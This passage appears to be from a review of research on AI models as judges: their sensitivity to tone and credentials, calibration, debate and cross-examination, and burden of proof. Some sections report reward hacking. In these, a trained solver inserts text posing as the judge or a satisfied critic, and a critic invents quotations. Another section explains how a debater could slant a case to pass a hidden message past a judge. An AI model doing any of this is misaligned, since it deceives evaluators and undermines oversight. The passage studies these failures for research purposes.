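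When a judge gave only a verdict and a short explanation, the assertive wording moved 4% to 11% of outcomes toward the assertive summary. About half to two-thirds of the explanations also matched the new tone, for example by treating certainty as precision. Someone who read only the explanation would think the judge had found a real difference in quality.

Asking the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made the problem slightly worse, with shifts of 8% to 14%. With a list of criteria, a confident tone can count more than once, because an assertive summary can seem both more fluent and more accurate.

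Tapwal and colleagues had more success with a method they call Proof-Before-Preference, which splits the decision into three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary under the four criteria. Each note has to quote or point to the passage that supports it, and the judge may not yet say which summary it prefers.
2. The researchers lock the notes, and the judge scores each summary from the notes alone.
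3. The scores are added up, and the total decides the winner.

This reduced the shift to between 0% and 2%. The judge still sees the assertive wording while it takes notes. The method presumably works because each note has to be based on a particular passage, and an overall tone of certainty is hard to quote.

Some of the improvement comes from ties. Judges that gave a direct verdict almost never called two equivalent summaries equal, while judges using the three steps did so 82% to 94% of the time. A tie is the right answer for equivalent summaries, but a judge that calls many ties might also miss real differences, and a court would need to know how often. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals either, so the smaller gaps between methods may be due to chance.

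Hedged wording can hurt a claim too. Tapwal and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which AI judges marked down answers that expressed uncertainty, while people did not. An honest claimant who writes "I think it was in March" could therefore be rated lower than one who writes "It was in March." Lawyers already coach witnesses to avoid such phrases, and AI judges with this preference would reward that coaching.

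### Titles and endorsements

Jurors who can't follow an expert's reasoning tend to rely on the expert's credentials. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, found much the same in language models. They gave 11 open models multiple-choice exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, and added one line saying, without reasons, that a person of a given rank thought the answer was, for instance, B. Only the person's rank changed, ranging in the medical questions from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician.

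Wrong endorsements generally misled models more when the endorser had a higher rank. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly without help. The model's accuracy fell by two points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. It fell by 36 points, to 19%, when the endorser was a physician, and the model also became more certain of its answers. Models that reason at length before answering were about as easy to mislead as the others.

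Deferring to a physician can be reasonable. When the physician endorsed the correct answer, the same model's accuracy rose to 92%. If real physicians were right nine times out of ten, a model that reacted this way would average about 85%, compared with 54% on its own. By the same arithmetic, the endorsements would improve its accuracy as long as physicians were right more than about 48% of the time. The danger is that anyone can type the word "physician." A court checks an expert's qualifications before she testifies, but an AI judge that reads an unverified claim of expertise has no such protection.

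An expert's writing style may sway a model even without a professional title. Mammen and colleagues compared models' internal activity on answers written in a professor's style and equally correct answers in a high-school student's style. None of this text contained titles, yet when they subtracted the difference in activity while a model was answering, experts' wrong endorsements misled it less. Expert style and expert rank therefore seem to share some internal representation, which would help explain why polished legal or medical prose persuades models.

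These models were answering exam questions, though, and a model that judges other people's claims may react differently. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

### What improved between 2024 and 2026

In the most recent comparison, from October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues used a published collection of bias tests to compare two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each judge read two answers to a question and picked the better one. The researchers knew which answer was supposed to win, so they could see whether a cue made the judge less accurate.

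The best-known bias of AI judges, favoring an answer because of its position, has almost disappeared in newer models. Beyond the verdicts that changed by chance, swapping the order of the two answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for the two older judges, and at most six in 100 for any newer one. None of the newer judges showed a clear bias toward answers said to be preferred by most people or to come from a famous model. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded answers padded with redundant sentences, while all five newer judges penalized them, even when the padded answer was better.

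Emotional tone and citations affected the newer judges as much as the older ones. In the tone test, a model rewrote answers to math and science questions to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. One angry answer to an arithmetic question about the price of two cars began, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Together, padding and emotional rewrites reduced the newer judges' accuracy on math and science questions from 94–98% to 77–84%.

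This probably overstates the effect of tone alone. The better answer in each pair was better mainly because it was clearer, and rewriting an answer to sound angry can make it less clear. Still, people who write to a benefits office or an asylum board are often angry or afraid. Juries penalize some complainants for showing too little emotion, but an AI judge might penalize a claimant for expressing too much of it in writing.

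The result for citations is also hard to interpret. The judges tended to turn against an answer with a citation attached, even when it was the better answer, so they were reacting to the citation and not to the quality of the answer. This could be good judgment, since the citations were fake and some were implausible. Only a test with real sources could show whether the judges would penalize a claimant for citing a genuine document.

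Newer judges may have improved because they reason more before they answer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a small model, Qwen3 4B, kept about 91% of its verdicts under a range of misleading cues with reasoning switched on, and about 85% with it switched off. It was also about ten points more accurate with reasoning on. But reasoning didn't consistently make Suttle and Lillis's judges harder to sway, and it didn't protect the models in the endorsement experiment.

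### Cheaper judges

An agency with millions of claims may not want to pay for the best AI judge. Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied a cheaper kind, the typed decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation. Most are language models retrained for this purpose. A typical 2026 language model cost 37 times as much per judgment as a typed decision model and took six times as long.

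The eight typed models had some of the same faults as older ones. All of them changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, although every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Five were also swayed by a claim that most people preferred the worse answer. Two of these five were built on Qwen3.8-27B, which changed only six verdicts in 100 in response to that claim, while the typed versions changed 26 and 27. Any of three differences could explain the increase: the retraining, the lack of a written explanation or the form of the request. Tone had the largest effect. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical typed model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

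The typed models' probabilities help identify which verdicts a cue is likely to reverse. When a model gave its choice a probability below 60%, most kinds of cue reversed about 30% of verdicts, compared with 3% above 90%. An agency could pass the low-probability cases to a better judge. But an emotional tone or a fake citation added to the better answer often reversed high-probability verdicts too. The probabilities can also be inaccurate. On everyday questions, one model, Solar Decide, gave its choices an average probability of 90% but was right 67% of the time.

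Asking a typed model to compare two options in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes its preference for one position. Lukassen and colleagues found that this doubled the cost and changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points. Averaging doesn't remove the influence of tone, which is the same in both orders. Adding a second judge may not help much either, because the typed models and the newer language models tended to make mistakes on the same prompts.

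### Telling liars from honest people

An AI judge that resists all of these cues could still be a poor lie detector. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, could tell if people in recordings were lying. Its best accuracy across 12 experiments was about 58%, close to the 54% that human observers average. That result came from statements about how people felt about their friends, which the model leaned toward believing.

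In interviews about cheating, the same model called more than three-quarters of the people liars. When the share of liars was made realistic, so that most interviewees were honest, its accuracy on one set of interviews fell to about 16%. People who judged such interviews had been right more than 70% of the time. The model scored so low because it called people liars by default when most were honest, not because it had learned anything useful about lying.

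Newer models may well do better, but the reversal matters more than the scores. The same model tended to judge people truthful in one setting and deceptive in another. A vendor that tested it only on statements about friends would not have known how it would judge people under questioning. An agency would therefore need to test a lie detector on the kind of interview it conducts.

### Whether AI claimants know when they are right

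A judge that leans toward assertive claims does less harm if assertive claims are usually true. When models make the claims, that depends on how well calibrated the models are, and they seem to be badly calibrated when they argue. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models argue policy questions in 60 debates and privately asked each side how likely it was to win. Because only one side can win, the two answers should add up to 100%, so the researchers could detect overconfidence without deciding who was right.

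On average, the models put their chances of winning at 73% before the debate and 83% by the last round. In about 62% of debates, both sides ended up claiming a chance of 75% or more. Confidence rose even when a model was arguing against a copy of itself and the researchers had told it that its chance was 50%. After three rounds of arguing for its side, a model has mostly its own arguments to base its estimate on. Human witnesses similarly grow more certain as they prepare for cross-examination.

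Models also differ in how often they admit ignorance. The AI testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often they guess when they don't know the answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The rate for Gemini 4 Argon was 4%, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

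Suppose both models know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first also guesses wrongly on about 24 of the other 40, so 72% of the answers it gives are right. The second guesses wrongly on one or two, so about 97% of its answers are right. A judge should trust the second far more, but if both models state their answers without hedging, it can't tell them apart by the wording. It could if it knew each model's record, but the record has to come from a similar task, because a model that declines to guess at facts may still overrate its own side of an argument.

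## Experiments on debate and cross-examination before AI judges

When a judge has no record of how often a model is right, it can still hear from an opponent who attacks the model's claims. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed such a procedure in 2018 and named it debate. They meant it as a way for people to check AI systems that know more than they do. A typical debate has four steps:

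1. Two AI systems, often copies of the same model, receive a question and opposite answers to defend.
2. They take turns arguing for a few rounds, and each can attack what the other wrote.
3. The judge, a person or a weaker model, can question either side.
4. The judge picks a winner. A developer who is training the models then rewards the winning side.

Researchers hope that exposing a falsehood in a debate is easier than defending one. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues unopposed for an assigned answer. The judge can question the consultant, but the assigned answer is wrong half the time.

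*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) includes a history of early debate experiments, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates between people did not help judges answer hard questions about a long text. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between models did help when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Another team got less consistent results that year when the debaters had no such advantage.

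### One adviser or two

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared the two procedures on claims about Covid-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half who thought the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines and masks. Participants judged a claim true or false, went through three rounds with either one or two copies of GPT-4o, and then judged the claim again. The models could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages, but participants had only the models' arguments to judge by.

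| Procedure | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| Consultancy, consultant right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultancy, consultant wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |

A single consultant raised accuracy more than a debate did when the consultant was right, but lowered it a lot when the consultant was wrong. Overall, participants were 60% accurate after hearing a consultant, slightly less than before. They ended up agreeing with 84% of the consultants who were right and 63% of those who were wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. In debates, the right side won 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%, a ratio of about 2.3.

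The researchers balanced true and false claims, so participants who had become more suspicious of everything would have lost about as much accuracy on the true claims as they gained on the false ones. Debate therefore seems to have improved participants' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

Debate also made participants better calibrated. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy, in which participants heard only one side, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so they would have scored better by always saying "50%".

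The comparison is flawed because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two procedures. All 68 did consultancy first, and 51 were then chosen for debate, partly for how thoughtfully they had taken part. The debate judges were therefore more careful and more practiced. This could account for part of debate's ten-point lead, but it can't easily explain why a wrong consultant did so much damage.

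The researchers also used models as judges. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right 70.7% of the time, both close to the human figure. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to between 77% and 79% when its instructions included the background and Covid beliefs of one of the human participants. It isn't clear why including a person's beliefs, some of them mistaken, would help.

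Only models judged a second set of claims, which were about climate change. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer again lowered their accuracy sharply. Debate gave steadier results, though GPT-4o's still depended partly on whether the right side spoke first. About 80% of the climate claims were true, so a judge could score well by calling every claim true. The Qwen judge only sometimes did better after a debate than with no arguments. Debate can beat consultancy fairly easily, since half of the consultants argue for something false.

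### Advisers who are usually right

Most people who consult a model get the answer it rates as best, which is usually correct, rather than a falsehood it was told to defend. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that researchers should compare new procedures with this arrangement, known as open consultancy. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any procedure had beaten it.

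Their own main experiment didn't either. They hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, researched online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same model, that they could research to check its answer.

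Participants with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done as well by accepting every answer without reading it.

Researching the model's answer also made people more confident in it, even when it was wrong. One participant who had become surer of a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." Finding no contradiction is good evidence for an answer only if the search would have found one had the answer been wrong. That was doubtful here, since experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson to the right answer.

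Participants moved less toward wrong answers than toward right ones, so they had some sensitivity to whether an answer was right. The list of questions reduced that sensitivity, because participants who had the list moved just as far toward wrong answers as those without it, but less far toward right ones. An ordinary skepticism effect would also have made them doubt the wrong answers more.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to debate, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions. Those who also read a single argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't. The model alone scored 75%. Each side had only one argument and no replies, so this is evidence against only the simplest version of debate.

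Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment in which people who questioned a model before answering outscored both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, those who asked the model more were right less often. Hard questions probably prompt more questioning, so the questioning itself may have done no harm. But the pattern fits people who answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which gives no protection when the model is wrong and the person doesn't know the answer.

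### Training a model against a critic

In the experiments so far, the models argued without further training. Developers also use AI judges to train models, a method usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A model trained this way can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which wrote a short attack on the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers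 but used them only for measurement.

Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Before training was a third finished, it was inserting comments that posed as the judge or as a satisfied critic about 90% of the time. In one late solution, to a problem about a secretary who types letters from a pile, the solver assumed, without justification, when the last letter would arrive and got a wrong answer of 128. It added that the critic "can't find flaws" and that this was an "Easy win," and the judge accepted the answer. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

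With a critic, the solver did not develop these habits. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, and then stayed near that peak. This stability matters more than the two-point gain over the baseline, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The researchers also tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 if the two are unrelated. The correlation fell steadily in the baseline but persisted for much longer under debate. Stricter judging alone would not produce this result, so debate preserved the judge's sensitivity. Some of the delay may be due to slower learning, because the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and spent only half of each training batch on solutions. A model that learns more slowly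 should also take longer to learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

The critic did not have to be honest for this to work. In most runs it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it received more reward whenever the solver lost, and by the end it rarely conceded anything. Some objections identified real gaps, while others were quibbles about the problem's wording.

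A partisan critic needs limits, however. In early runs with no length cap, the critic won almost every time by writing more and more, so the researchers limited it to 50–150 words. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic learned to bluff and made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge.

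Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which debate training made solutions more accurate but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect these results differed from their own because Wells and colleagues used easier problems and limited how long their model could reason. Adding an opponent therefore doesn't protect a judge under all conditions.

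The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment also followed a rule much like a burden of proof. A solver could use standard undergraduate results without proving them, but if it relied on a more advanced theorem or a published solution without including a complete proof, the judge was to count the whole solution as incorrect. The instructions included a warning that the solver might cite results that don't exist. The rule makes sense for a judge that can't look anything up, though it will also reject some correct solutions that cite real theorems. It applied with and without the critic, so it can't explain the difference between the two conditions, and the researchers did not test its effect separately.

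### Challenging one step at a time

A judge may be unable to follow a long argument even with a critic's help. In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a formal version of cross-examination in which the judge has to check at most one step. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) explain in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the question must be answerable through a long series of small yes-or-no steps, some of which may call for human judgment, such as whether an engineer would call a crack serious.

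1. The claimant commits to a probability that the next step comes out "yes," given the earlier steps it depends on.
2. The opponent accepts that probability or challenges it.
3. If the opponent accepts, a random draw that neither side controls settles the step in line with the stated probability, and they move on.
4. If the opponent challenges, the argument ends there. The judge samples that one step many times, for instance by asking many engineers about the crack. The claimant loses if the stated probability is off by more than a set margin, and otherwise wins.
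5. If the opponent never challenges, the result of the last step is the verdict.

An opponent who challenges an accurate step loses the whole case, so the opponent has reason to challenge only real errors. Lawyers face no such penalty, and in experiments their questioning methods led witnesses to abandon correct answers as well as wrong ones. In the formal version, a claimant with a true claim can win at least two-thirds of the time, whatever the opponent does. The procedure is therefore designed to distinguish true claims from false ones, provided that the question breaks into small steps and the opponent can spot the faulty one.

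Checking a challenged step takes the judge a lot of work, though the amount does not grow with the length of the argument. Small errors can add up over many steps, so the margin has to be tiny. In the easiest case that Holland and colleagues' theorems cover, the margin is 1/600, and the judge needs about 20 million samples of a single step. An agency could not ask people that many times, though it might ask a model that imitates them.

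Holland and colleagues prove that even an accurate procedure leaves the claimant some freedom. There are usually many ways to win, and a claimant with a second aim can choose among them. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe but also wants the judge to think that the owners neglected it. Every piece of evidence can be accurate and the verdict correct, but the selection can still suggest neglect. A judge who later has to decide who pays for the repairs would then start with a slanted impression of the owners.

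In the formal model, the claimant does this by nudging each stated probability slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message. If the nudge is below 1/(16d), where 1/(4d) is the judge's margin, the chance of winning changes by less than about 1.5 percentage points. But the information that leaks out grows with the number of steps:

information revealed ∝ (size of nudge)² × number of steps

The growth stops once the judge could work out the whole message. With a margin of 1/600, a nudge this small would probably take hundreds of thousands of steps to reveal much, so the problem mainly affects very long arguments or judges with looser margins.

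As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent also challenge the average error over a run of recent steps. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a steady slant, so a run of 100 steps can expose a slant about ten times smaller than a single step can. With this check, a claimant who reports honestly still wins at least 60% of the time when the claim is true, and one with a persistent slant above the new limit wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has to do more checking, and a claimant who varied the direction of the slant might still pass. These results are theorems about an idealized procedure, and nobody has shown that language models would behave this way.

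### Cross-examining an expert before a model

Courtroom cross-examination is much looser, and a model can read a transcript of it. Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, repeated Garrett, Scurich and Crozier's second firearms experiment with GPT-4o as the juror. In the test case, a masked man fired a gun during a failed robbery, and an examiner compared the bullet with a gun police took from the defendant two days later. The researchers varied the examiner's conclusion in seven ways, included or left out the cross-examination, and gave the model a critical scientific report on such evidence in half the runs. They collected 200 responses to each of the 28 versions, or 5,600 in all.

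In the human experiment, cross-examination did not change verdicts. GPT-4o returned 521 guilty verdicts in 2,800 responses without cross-examination and four in 2,800 with it. The change was largest when the examiner used wording that the U.S. Department of Justice recommends. With that wording, the model convicted 76% of the time when it had no report and no cross-examination, and never after it read the cross-examination.

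The lawyer's questions revealed that the examiner relied on personal judgment, had no formal rule for what counts as a match, claimed never to have made an error and had not heard of the scientific report. GPT-4o seems to have needed this information. It got 56% of 90 true-or-false questions about the report's contents right, no better than guessing. Giving it the report had about the same effect as the cross-examination, leaving one guilty verdict in 2,800 responses.

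The model responded to a criticism that people had ignored. But as in the human experiment, the examiner's method was equally weak in every version, so this result doesn't show a sensitivity effect.

When the examiner called the comparison inconclusive, cross-examination raised the model's estimate that the defendant had fired the gun. This suggests that the model was giving less weight to the examiner's testimony whichever way it pointed, rather than leaning toward acquittal. That is still skepticism about the witness, and it may have been justified.

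The model also convicted less often than people did at a given level of suspicion. When the examiner reported some kind of match, people put the chance that the defendant had fired the gun at about 68% on average and convicted 59% of the time. The model's average was about 61%, and it convicted 13% of the time. Most lawyers would say that 61% falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the model's verdicts are easier to defend than the people's.

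Two hundred responses from one model are also more like one juror answering 200 times than 200 jurors. They show precisely how the August 2024 version of GPT-4o reacted to this case, but another model or case could give a very different result.

### Questions that fit the argument

A hostile lawyer chooses questions that help one side. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tried a more neutral method. It is based on the work of Douglas Walton, who studied common patterns of argument. Each pattern comes with critical questions that someone using it should be able to answer. For example, an argument from expert opinion raises the question of whether the person cited is an expert in the relevant field.

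Nine models each gave verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas, reasoning before each verdict and justifying it afterward. Another model identified the main pattern in the reasoning and, separately, in the justification, and wrote critical questions to suit the case. The model that had given the verdict answered them. Two AI judges then scored whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

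The models mostly defended themselves well. Judges recorded a failure in 18% of defenses, usually because the reasons didn't adequately support the conclusion. Models contradicted or abandoned their original argument in only 2%. Weak defenses were no shorter than strong ones, but they contained more hedges such as "might" and "could." The models may have been dodging the questions, or they may have recognized a good objection and narrowed their claims. The scoring doesn't distinguish between the two, so an honest concession may lower a model's score as much as an evasion does.

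The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the experiment could show neither sensitivity nor skepticism. It measured how well a model defends a verdict, which a skilled advocate can do even when the verdict is wrong. The method looks more useful for catching arguments with internal flaws, whether in a claimant's case or an AI judge's draft decision.

It also found that, in at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each of the eight models whose reasoning the researchers could read reached its verdict with one pattern of argument and justified it with another. The written justifications also held up slightly worse under questioning. Someone who appeals against an automated decision may therefore be challenging reasons that did not produce it.

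### Advocates who outrun the judge

All of these procedures depend on a judge who can recognize the better argument, and AI systems are becoming extremely persuasive. In four experiments covering 18,978 conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers, even when the human experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

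If such a system can persuade people of almost anything, a judge's verdict depends more on the advocates than on the truth. But in these experiments the AI was trying to persuade the person it was talking to, with no rival to answer it. That is closer to consultancy than to debate, and in Rahman and colleagues' experiment a wrong adviser did the most damage in consultancy. In a debate, an equally skilled opponent can point out what the first speaker left out.

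The objection is harder to answer when one side has a stronger advocate, because the AI judges that Suttle and Lillis tested sided with the stronger advocate more than half the time. Giving both sides the same model would remove much of this difference in strength.

Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the AI's advantage to how quickly it can produce large amounts of information. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the critic also won by sheer volume until the researchers capped its length. A word limit may therefore protect a judge better than an instruction to ignore persuasive language. Kenton and colleagues' judge received that instruction, and the solver still fooled it. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

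Even when debaters are equally skilled and their arguments are equally long, the honest one can lose, because a dishonest debater can build an argument so tangled that the opponent can't find the flaw. Holland and colleagues note that a newer form of debate, published in 2025, lets an honest side win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, but only under certain assumptions about the argument's stability.

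The experiments may also make debate look more effective than it is, because they have to assign one side a false answer. Henselmans and colleagues cite work showing that models argue less persuasively, and sometimes concede, when they are assigned a position that contradicts the evidence. A model trained to win, or a claimant who sincerely believes something false, would not have that handicap.

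## Tests of proof thresholds and independent confirmation in AI judging

A debate always ends with a winner, even when neither side has shown that its answer is true. A burden of proof lets the judge reject an unproven claim. AI judges need one because some of them accept nearly every claim they read.

### Judges that accept almost everything

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback to help high-school students fix mistakes in 366 Python programs the students had written. All 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. The researchers checked these judgments against labels from human experts, who had reviewed the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

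At those rates, a judge accepts 96% of correct claims and 75% of wrong ones, so an acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 0.96/0.75, or about 1.3. It raises the probability that a claim is correct from 50% to only about 56%, an increase similar to that from a stranger's judgment that someone is lying. For an acceptance to bring a claim up to a criminal standard of 91%, the claim would have to start at about 89%. A rejection is much more informative and would lower the probability from 50% to about 14%.

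Overall accuracy hides the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with these rates would be right about 91% of the time, while one that accepted all feedback without reading it would be right about 92.5% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback on beginners' code, the most of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. The judges dated from 2023 to 2025 and assessed only this kind of feedback, so newer models may do better, and other tasks may give different results. In criminal cases, accepting the account on file favors the prosecution. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) reports that systems that predict verdicts usually learn from the facts as prosecutors state them, and that they lean substantially toward "guilty." To reduce this bias, the paper adds AI lawyers that argue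 the case before the system decides.

One of the two remedies Jain and colleagues tested was a veto, which rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. If a claim had a 50% chance of being valid, acceptance under the veto would raise that chance only to 58%.

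The other remedy corrects for the judges' known error rates. If g is the share of a model's outputs that are valid, then:

share accepted = g × (rate of accepting valid outputs) + (1 − g) × (rate of accepting invalid outputs)

Suppose a judge with the rates above, which accepts 96% of valid outputs and 75% of invalid ones, accepts 93% of a model's outputs. If g is the share of outputs that are valid, then 0.93 = 0.96g + 0.75(1 − g), so only about 86% of the outputs are valid. Jain and colleagues estimated the error rates of all 14 judges together, using human labels for five models. Their largest error in estimating how often a model's feedback was valid was then 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points with the veto and 17.6 points with a single judge.

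This correction can help a developer compare models, but it can't be used to decide individual cases. It estimates that about 140 of 1,000 outputs are wrong without identifying any of them. A benefits agency could use it to estimate how many claims it was wrongly accepting, but each claimant would still get the uncorrected verdict.

### Probabilities that a threshold can use

A standard of proof such as 91% requires a judge that gives each claim a well-calibrated probability. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test on 490 pairs of answers, in which the judge stated how likely it was that answer A was better. When the judge gave A a probability above 80%, its estimates averaged 88%, but A was better only 76% of the time. When it gave A between 60% and 80%, its estimates averaged 69%, but A was better only 46% of the time. An agency with a 60% threshold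 would therefore have accepted the claims in this lower range, although more than half of them were wrong. These figures are rough because the 490 pairs were split across five such ranges.

Developers can also read the probability that a model assigns internally to the word it is about to write, but these probabilities were less accurate. Averaged over the five ranges, they were off by 27 percentage points, while the stated probabilities were off by 12. The model's answer is usually fixed by the time it writes its verdict, so the internal probabilities cluster near 0 and 100%.

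*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) also describes AI judges as overconfident and proposes estimating their certainty with simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity. Such a correction needs cases with known answers, and one that works on one kind of case may fail on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats this as a separate way for a judge to fail, because it can happen even when nobody is trying to exploit the judge.

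Calibration is also an average, so a judge could be right on 90% of the claims it gives a 90% probability and still be right far less often on the angrily worded ones among them. Lukassen and colleagues found that good calibration did not protect their cheaper judges against bias. An agency would have to check calibration separately for the groups it worries about, such as claimants who write without a lawyer.

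### Leaving a claim unproven

A judge that applies a proof threshold also needs an answer for claims that fall short of it. Fact-checking systems can often answer "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence" as well as "supported" or "refuted." In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested how well AI judges use these answers on 285 claims, each with evidence that human fact-checkers had collected. The table shows how often each judge picked a side when the fact-checkers had not, and how often it was right when the evidence favored one side.

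| Judge | Picked a side on conflicting evidence (150 claims) | Picked a side on insufficient evidence (35 claims) | Right on one-sided evidence (100 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 9% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 20% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 29% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 20% | 68% |

The instructions strongly encouraged the judges to answer "conflicting" by listing when to use it and giving three worked examples. When Xu's instructions only named the four possible answers, the judges picked a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

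The judges could often identify the conflict when asked about it directly. In a fresh session, Xu asked each one whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both, quoting a passage for each side, on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had picked a side. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. The question itself drew attention to the conflict, so the models may not have taken it into account when they gave their verdicts. Still, the results suggest that asking a separate question about the evidence before the verdict would catch some of these errors.

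A higher confidence threshold would catch few of the cases where a panel wrongly picks a side. An earlier panel of three models averaged 90% confidence when it wrongly picked a side and 93% when it correctly did so. For example, it answered "refuted" with 96% confidence to the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods.

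The study's main weakness is that many readers would call that a fair verdict. Nobody independently confirmed the "conflicting" labels. Courts also regularly decide cases with conflicting evidence by working out which evidence is stronger. By a court's standards, a judge that picks a side is making a mistake only if neither side's evidence is strong enough. Xu's results for insufficient evidence come closer to showing a failure to apply the burden of proof, but they rest on just 35 claims.

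Other studies have also found that models tend to answer when they shouldn't. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) discusses people who use AI without a lawyer and may not know which facts matter. It cites a 2025 study in which models filled in missing facts without saying so and then answered 41% of the time. In another study it cites, training models to reason made them 24% worse at declining to answer. A model that answers without enough information may still be right, because it sometimes learned the answer in training, as *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out. In a legal dispute, that would be like a juror deciding from something she had read at home, which the losing side had no chance to see or challenge.

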